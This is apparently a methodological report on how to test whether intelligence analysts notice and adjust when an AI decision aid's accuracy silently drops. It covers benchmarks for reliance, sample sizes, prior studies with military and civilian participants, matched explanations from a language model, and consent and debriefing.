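| Could the analyst have detected the drop? | Usually not within 40 items | Yes, after roughly 10 to 24 items |
| Did it cross the point where reliance should change? | Yes, for an analyst who is 70% accurate | Yes, for the same analyst |
| Which items show whether reliance stayed off the benchmark? | 41–80 | 65–80 |
| Which control group is needed? | Constant 90% aid, no feedback | Constant 90% aid, with feedback |
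| What can the results show at most? | Reliance was too high | Reliance was too high and analysts neglected evidence |

Suppose the analysts without feedback switch in 72% of disagreements before the drop and 68% after it, and about as many of them report a decline as in the constant group. At 68%, an analyst expects 25.3 correct answers in the second phase, nearly three fewer than they would without over-relying on the aid. The experimenter can report that reliance was too high and that there was no sign that anyone noticed the drop. It would be unfair to call these analysts careless. The sensible next step is to give them a way to track the aid's accuracy.

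Now suppose the analysts with feedback still switch in 65% of disagreements over items 65–80. An ideal observer would know about the drop by then, so a lack of evidence is a poor explanation for their behavior. The experimenter then asks both groups how often the aid was right on the last 20 items. If the drop group's average answer is 80% and the constant group's is 82%, their estimates differ by only 2 points, although the accuracy they saw differed by 30. That is good evidence of neglect. The comparison with the constant group matters because people often underestimate a good aid.

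An average answer of 70% would be harder to interpret. An analyst who learns as slowly as the typical ship-classification student would be near that figure by item 80. That analyst has used the evidence, but gradually, which is reasonable for an aid whose accuracy seldom changes. A longer second phase would separate slow learners from people who aren't learning, and it would provide more data on each analyst. Items 65–80 contain only about seven disagreements per analyst, which is enough for an average over 20 people but far too few to fault any one of them.

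If the average answer is close to 60% and the switch rate is still 65%, the analysts know the aid has got worse and are following it anyway, so more feedback won't help much. The experimenter should look at the analysts' confidence in their own answers and at how tired they were by then.

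## Running the experiment with intelligence analysts

No published experiment appears to have lowered an aid's accuracy without warning while professional intelligence analysts were using it, though agencies may have run such tests without publishing them. The closest published studies used military participants, members of the public doing analyst-like tasks, or analysts working without an aid.

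### Military participants

In the closest design, McGuire and Bernkopf (2023, *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*) tested 80 people at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, 75 of them on active duty. Participants had to work out a pattern by choosing which of three numbers came next. On each trial they answered, saw the advice of one of two AI partners, and answered again. One partner was right 90% of the time and the other 60%, but the experimenters told participants that both were about 90% accurate. The partners swapped every ten trials, over 40 practice trials and 100 main ones.

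Each participant therefore worked with two partners of different accuracy, but neither partner's accuracy changed. Participants had to learn that two named aids differed, which is probably easier than noticing that a single aid has got worse, because they could keep comparing the two. They did learn the difference: they rated the 90% partner as more accurate than the 60% partner and switched to its answer more often.

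Depending on the condition, participants switched to the weaker partner's answer in 51% to 60% of disagreements. By the benchmark, this was probably too low, although McGuire and Bernkopf describe it as aligned with the partner's accuracy of 60%. Participants' first answers differed from their partners' on 56% of trials. If their errors were unrelated to the partners' errors, participants were right only about half the time on their own. An analyst with that accuracy who couldn't tell which of their own answers were more reliable should have switched to even the 60% partner's answer in every disagreement.

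The experiment also varied stress and motivation. Every participant earned 40 cents per correct answer, but only half knew this. Among men under high stress, switch rates for the two partners differed by 27 points for those who knew about the money and 10 points for those who didn't. This is weak evidence about incentives, because the subgroup had only about 30 men and the effect did not appear in the full sample, but it is still a good reason to give every group of analysts the same incentives.

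Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant decided ten times whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, with seven or ten seconds for each decision. On most items they then saw advice attributed to an algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier participants of similar age who had also attended university.

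The aid's accuracy never changed in either experiment. Its advice on each item was randomly right or wrong, so however the survey described it, it was right about half the time, which is no better than guessing between the two possible answers. The cadets switched after 8.5% of recommendations from a well-tested source and 4.6% of those from a source still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The difference shows that the cadets responded to the description, which was reasonable because they had no cause to doubt it. Kahn and colleagues take it as a sign of good calibration, but the well-tested source was right no more often than the other, so the result is not evidence that the cadets' reliance would follow an aid's actual accuracy.

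The main finding is that cadets followed the algorithm's incorrect advice on 3.9% of the easier trials and civilians on 9.0%. The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, on 44% and 45% of trials. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials on which the algorithm contradicted the person's first answer. However, their total of 516 cadet trials is very close to the 524 expected if they had counted every easier trial with algorithmic advice (236 cadets × 5 trials × 4/9).

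In that case, a cadet who was already right and received advice that agreed is counted as rejecting correct advice. Cadets were right 77% of the time during practice. At that accuracy, only about 30 of their 229 apparent rejections would be real. The result for incorrect advice is less vulnerable to this problem, because people who are usually right have more chances to be misled by wrong advice, yet cadets still followed it less. The gap also remained after a statistical adjustment for practice accuracy. But the two surveys took place three years apart and the cadets volunteered, so the comparison can't show that military training caused the gap.

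### Analyst-like tasks and working analysts

Hoye, Caylor and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Trust and Automation in an Intelligence Analyst Decisional Guidance*, gave 458 people three simulated intelligence tasks and an automated aid. The aid annotated text in one of three ways, which varied between people, but there is no sign that the researchers varied its accuracy. People who trusted the aid more also performed better. The title mentions an intelligence analyst, but in the abstract the researchers call the 458 people only "participants". Kase, Vanni and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Assisted Machine Information Exploitation*, describe a pilot in which four of the same researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The 458 were therefore probably online workers too, though the pilot doesn't prove it.

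The same group of Army researchers tested software that marks up names and events in text. In the first experiment in *Human Interaction with the Output of Information Extraction Systems* (Zaroukian, Caylor and colleagues, 2019), people understood the text better without the markup. For the second, the researchers made the markup by hand to be as accurate as possible, so the aid's quality differed between experiments. In *Differences in Trust Between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, 126 participants chose a route for a military convoy from conflicting human and automated advice. Their trust in the automation fell as their workload rose.

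Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, tested 50 working UK analysts on Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique in which analysts rate how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis. Those who used it were slightly less accurate than those who worked however they liked. The experiment had no decision aid, but its sample gives a realistic idea of which analysts will be available to test one. The researchers recruited through a training course. The analysts had an average of 14 months' experience and took part during working hours without extra pay.

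| Participants | Did the aid's accuracy vary? | Did it vary within each person? |
|---|---|---|
| 80 people at the Naval Postgraduate School | Yes, 90% and 60% | Yes, between two named aids |
| 9,000 adults in nine countries | No, right about half the time | No |
| 236 West Point cadets and 702 civilians | No, right about half the time | No |
| 458 people, probably online workers | No sign of it | No sign of it |
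| Readers of marked-up text | Yes, software or hand-made markup | No, between experiments |
| 126 people choosing convoy routes | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| 50 working UK analysts | No aid | No aid |

### How analysts say they gain and lose trust

Dorton and Harper (2022), in *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, asked intelligence professionals to describe an incident at work when they had gained or lost trust in an AI system. They most often mentioned the system's performance and whether they could understand its output. Dorton (2022), in *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, reexamined the 30 incidents and found 27 ways other people had affected a participant's trust.

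Most of these came before the participant had used the system. Ten concerned whether users or subject experts had helped develop it, and seven concerned the people who supplied or labelled its data. One participant lost trust because the labellers could not answer "I don't know". Some participants gained trust when people who hadn't used the AI reached the same conclusion, as when another intelligence cell confirmed a threat it had identified. Such checks can be wrong. In one incident, outside analysts said the AI must have been inaccurate, but it turned out to be right.

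Two participants lost trust because their colleagues had come to depend on the AI and could no longer spot its errors. Another said that finding the actual answer took "a month or longer", by which time others had already adopted the AI's figure.

Reliance can also fall because an aid is tiring to use, so an experimenter should keep the interface identical in both phases. MITRE's *ELATE* (2024), a guide for people who assess AI systems, quotes a user who began using a tool less because relevant information was hard to find, which made it harder for the user to trust the tool again after an earlier incident.

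These are participants' recollections of incidents they chose themselves. Nobody knows how accurate the systems were, so the recollections can't show whether analysts were right to gain or lose trust in them. They do suggest that an analyst alone at a screen lacks much of what shapes trust at work. Leaving out those influences makes the effect of accuracy easier to isolate, but an agency shouldn't assume that a team would also miss a drop in accuracy that its analysts missed alone. If a colleague independently checked every item and was right 80% of the time, those checks alone would give an ideal observer 20-to-1 evidence of the drop in about 40 items, compared with 98 for the analyst in the running example.

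### When each analyst can complete only 20 items

The running example takes half a minute per item, or 40 minutes for all 80. If each item came with a folder of reports that took ten minutes to read, 80 items would take more than 13 hours. Twenty items would take over three hours, about as much time as most agencies could spare.

| | 80 items each | 20 items each |
|---|---|---|
| Items in each phase | 40 | 10 |
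| Aid errors in each phase | 4, then 16 | 1, then 4 |
| Expected disagreements in each phase | 14, then 18 | 3, then 5 |
| Standard error of one analyst's change in switch rate | 17 points | 34 points |
| Average evidence of the drop at the end, without feedback | 3.4 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| Power to detect a 20-point fall, 20 analysts per group | 79% | 39% |
| Analysts per group for 80% power | 21 | 56 |

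The last two rows use the same rough assumptions as the earlier power calculation. With only 20 items, we can't learn anything useful about an individual analyst, and analysts without feedback have almost no chance of noticing the drop. Even with feedback, an analyst who learns as slowly as the typical ship-classification student would still think after the last item that the aid was more accurate than they were, so they would have no reason to stop following it.

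The aid makes only one error in the first phase, so each analyst sees either a miss or a false alarm. The experimenter has to balance the two across the group by giving half the analysts a miss and the other half a false alarm.

If the agency can provide only 50 analysts, as in the British experiment, the four-group design is not feasible. The experimenter should run only the drop group and the constant 90% group, with 25 analysts in each. If each analyst answers 20 items, the power to detect a 20-point fall is still only about 47%. With 80 items each, it is about 87%, so the experimenter should look for ways to get more answers from each analyst.

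Analysts could do the 80 items in four separate sessions of 20. The drop in the aid's accuracy after item 40 would then coincide with the break between the second and third sessions, so the experimenter should move it to the middle of the third session, after item 50. The aid would make 5 errors in the first 50 items and 12 in the last 30. The experimenter would need to ask analysts not to discuss the aid between sessions, and some analysts will not finish all four.

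Another way is to ask several questions about each folder. Four questions on each of 20 folders produce 80 answers, but answers about the same folder tend to be correlated, because an analyst who has misread one report may accept bad advice on all four questions. If that correlation is 0.3, the 80 answers carry about as much information as 80/(1 + 3 × 0.3), or 42, independent answers. This is roughly twice what one question per folder would provide, for little extra reading time.

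Short items with no folder are the easiest solution, and probably the best one for a first experiment on whether analysts adjust to a drop in the aid's accuracy. Such an experiment would not show whether analysts behave the same way after ten minutes of reading.

### Answers given as probabilities

Analysts often give a probability instead of choosing between two answers. This helps when items are scarce, because the experimenter can learn from every item, including those on which the analyst and the aid agree.

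Suppose an analyst is 70% sure that a vehicle is military, so the odds are 7 to 3. If the aid is equally accurate on military and non-military vehicles, and its errors are unrelated to the analyst's, a "military" recommendation from an aid that is 90% accurate should multiply those odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and a "non-military" recommendation should divide them by 9. For an aid that is 60% accurate, the factor is only 1.5. The analyst's final probability that the vehicle is military should then be as follows.

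| Aid's answer | 90% aid | 60% aid |
|---|---|---|
| "Military" | 95% | 78% |
| "Civilian" | 21% | 61% |

This gives a measure of reliance with its own benchmark:

reliance = change in log odds towards the aid's answer / ln[*a*/(1 − *a*)].

A score of 1 is ideal. If the aid's answer is "civilian" and the analyst's estimate drops from 70% to 50%, the log odds change by 0.85. The ideal change is 2.20 for the 90% accurate aid in the first phase and 0.41 for the 60% accurate aid in the second. The same revision therefore scores 0.39 in the first phase, less than half the ideal, and 2.1 in the second, about twice the ideal.

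The formula fails at 0% and 100%, where the log odds are infinite, so the experimenter has to set limits such as 1% and 99%. It also assumes that analysts are right 70% of the time when they say 70%. The experimenter can check this with practice items.

When there are more than two hypotheses, the probabilities people give often don't add up to 100%. Mandel and colleagues asked two groups of analysts how likely it was that a detained man belonged to each of four tribes, and both groups gave incoherent answers. Making each analyst's probabilities consistent and then averaging across analysts reduced the error by 61%. In an experiment on reliance, an analyst who only corrects inconsistent figures the second time could seem to have responded to the aid. Software that accepts only answers totaling 100% prevents this.

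The experimenter also has to decide what counts as a wrong probability from the aid. An event given a 70% probability will often fail to happen even if that probability is correct. The tribe problem avoids this difficulty because it states how common each tribe is and how often its members have each of 12 characteristics. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, the correct probabilities are about 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%. A correct aid could give these figures, and a wrong one could swap the 8% and the 46%.

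### Answers given as prose

A switch rate can't be calculated for a written assessment. The simplest remedy is to ask analysts for a probability on the main question before they see the aid's draft and again after they finish writing. Comparing the two probabilities shows whether the draft changed an analyst's judgment, but doesn't detect false details the analyst copied from it.

The experimenter can measure copying by planting a false claim in the draft. Suppose the source reports say that a convoy carried ammunition. Half the analysts get a draft that says ammunition, and the other half get one that says fuel. Two readers who don't know which draft each analyst had then check the finished assessments. If 60% of the second group write "fuel" and 5% of the first group do, the draft accounts for the difference of 55 percentage points. Each assessment can carry several planted claims. If each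 phase contains ten claims to check, for example, the experimenter could plant one in the first phase and four in the second.

Experimenters can also record how analysts use sources. In the first study in *Wires Crossed in A Digital World* (Chaparro Osman, Rebensky and colleagues, 2023), two people saw four good and two poor article recommendations for an intelligence question. They tended to open the good ones before deciding and to reject the poor ones unopened, partly because the poor ones' titles were irrelevant. Two people can't establish a pattern, but the example shows that analysts can screen out some bad advice at a glance. If opening sources takes effort and analysts open fewer while the aid is good, the experimenter should check whether they open more after its accuracy drops.

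### Explanations from a language model

A language model that drafts assessments will usually explain its answer, and the explanation can affect analysts' reliance as much as the answer does. If the wrong answers come with shorter or more hesitant explanations, a fall in reliance could be a reaction to the writing style rather than to the drop in accuracy. Fluent arguments for the wrong answers could also keep reliance high.

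The experimenter therefore needs two explanations for every item, one for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer, and can produce them in five steps.

1. Instruct the same model to argue for each answer in turn, with the same limits on length, the same number of cited reports and the same expressions of confidence.
2. Choose one kind of error for all the wrong explanations, such as leaving out a report that points the other way. Have the correct explanations leave out a report that doesn't matter, so that the number of citations gives nothing away.
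3. Show the explanations, without the case files, to people who don't know the answers, and have them rate clarity and persuasiveness.
4. Show other people both explanations for an item, again without the files, and ask them to guess which is correct. If they guess right much more than half the time, the wording gives the answer away.
5. Rewrite or discard the pairs that fail, then store the rest so that every analyst sees the same text.

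The fourth step matters most because two explanations can get the same ratings and still differ in a way readers notice. With 400 guesses, a result between about 45% and 55% is compatible with the wording giving no clue.

A correct explanation and a wrong one can't be made equal in every respect, because the wrong one has to omit, misread or invent something, and an analyst who checks the files may find the error. Checking the files is a legitimate way to notice an error, so the experimenter should keep it possible and equally difficult in both phases. An analyst can easily expose an invented report by looking for it, but has to know what is missing to notice an omitted one.

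Holding the wording constant makes it clearer why reliance changes, but some real models may write differently when they get worse. An analyst who misses the drop in accuracy in this experiment might have noticed a real one from the writing. If an agency wants to know how much the writing matters, the experimenter could give polished explanations to one group and plain ones to another, at the same accuracy. An experiment with 50 analysts won't have enough people to add this comparison.

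### Expertise and late feedback

Working analysts may be much better at the task than the people who tested the items. The cadets were right 77% of the time in practice, and the civilians 52%, barely better than guessing. If analysts are 85% accurate on images chosen for people who are 70% accurate, a 90% aid can add only two correct answers in 40. If they are 92% accurate, it can't help unless they know which of their answers are likely to be wrong. The experimenter has to test the items on analysts from the same specialism, and use harder ones if necessary.

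Expertise also makes a drop in the aid's accuracy easier to notice without feedback. If analysts notice a drop that students missed, that doesn't show that analysts are more attentive, because they may just have had better evidence.

In real work, analysts might learn some answers, but late. An experimenter can imitate this by revealing each answer after a fixed delay, which has to be short compared with the phase. If answers arrive 40 items late, an analyst finishes the running example before learning the answer to item 41, and so gets no feedback on the aid's accuracy after the drop. With a delay of ten items, analysts would still see the results of 30 items from the second phase. For a first experiment, comparing immediate feedback with no feedback is more informative, because it shows how analysts respond when the evidence is strongest and weakest.

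### Consent and deception

Not mentioning the drop in accuracy is a milder deception than lying about it. Participants at the Naval Postgraduate School heard that both partners were about 90% accurate, which was false for one of them. They also heard a cover story that a software company was evaluating the partners before using the software for more complex tasks on naval ships. The briefing in the running example makes no false claim about accuracy, though it lets analysts believe that a script is working software.

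Experimenters can state in the consent form that they will withhold some details until the end, without specifying which. They should also make clear that analysts can refuse, which needs particular care in an organisation with ranks. Trainers asked the British analysts to take part. A course director invited the cadets and offered a small amount of course credit, and 236 of 529 accepted. Neither arrangement is necessarily coercive, but an analyst may find it hard to refuse someone who assesses them. It is better if managers never learn who took part or how anyone scored, especially as the scores are such weak evidence about individuals.

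Afterwards, McGuire and Bernkopf explained the whole study to participants and asked again for permission to use their data, and one person refused. Asking again is good practice, but it can bias the results if analysts who followed the bad aid are embarrassed and withdraw more often than the rest. The experimenter should report how many people withdrew from each group.

Explaining the study to analysts also rules them out as future participants, along with any colleagues they tell about the hidden drop in the aid's accuracy. If possible, the experimenter should test everyone in a unit on the same day and explain the study to them together at the end. Otherwise, the experimenter should still explain it to each analyst before they go back to work, even if word spreads and the experiment loses some later participants.

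### What analysts take back to work

The most serious risk is that analysts will apply what they learned from a scripted aid to a real one. An analyst who watched the scripted aid fail 16 times in 40 may afterward reject good advice from the agency's own software, while one in the constant 90% group may trust that software too much.

A sentence of explanation at the end may not undo this. In experiments by Barg-Walkow and Rogers, people who were told an aid was less accurate than it really was kept underestimating it for days. They never learned that the figure was false, so a proper debriefing should do better, but it isn't certain to work.

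The experimenter can reduce the risk by giving the aid an invented name and an interface unlike the agency's. The debriefing should state that the errors were scripted, give the aid's accuracy in each phase, and make clear that neither figure applies to any tool the analysts use. It should also correct the false claims in the items, because an analyst who accepted one about a real place could repeat it in a report. That possibility is also a good reason to set the items in fictional countries.

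The experimenter can test whether the debriefing worked by asking analysts to estimate the accuracy of their real tool before the session and again two weeks later. Colleagues who haven't yet taken part give estimates at the same times. If only the participants' estimates have fallen, the experiment has changed their view of the tool, and the agency should correct that view by showing them the tool's actual record. The first time, the question should be one of several about software at work, so that it doesn't reveal what the session is about.

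### What student and online samples can tell an agency

Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the general public partly by arguing that they had no reason to expect people who identify aircraft for a living to differ at this task. The cadets' practice scores are evidence against that, because cadets were 25 points more accurate than civilians of their own age, even though they aren't professionals either. An analyst's own accuracy affects the benchmark, the number of disagreements with the aid and how soon a drop in the aid's accuracy becomes noticeable.

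Students and online workers can still help prepare the experiment by showing whether the instructions are clear and whether the wording of an explanation gives away the answer. They can also make up the groups that an agency can't fill, such as the reversed-order group. Their results are most likely to carry over to analysts if the analysts and these participants are about equally accurate on the items, which may mean giving the analysts harder ones.

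An experimenter could run the drop and constant groups twice, first with 200 online participants in each group and then with 20 analysts in each. Under the earlier assumptions, with 80 items per person, the effect of the drop would have a standard error of about 2 points online and 7 points among analysts. The difference in this effect between the two populations would be uncertain by about 15 points either way. If the drop lowered the switch rate by 20 points online and 12 among analysts, the experimenter couldn't tell whether analysts really adjust less.
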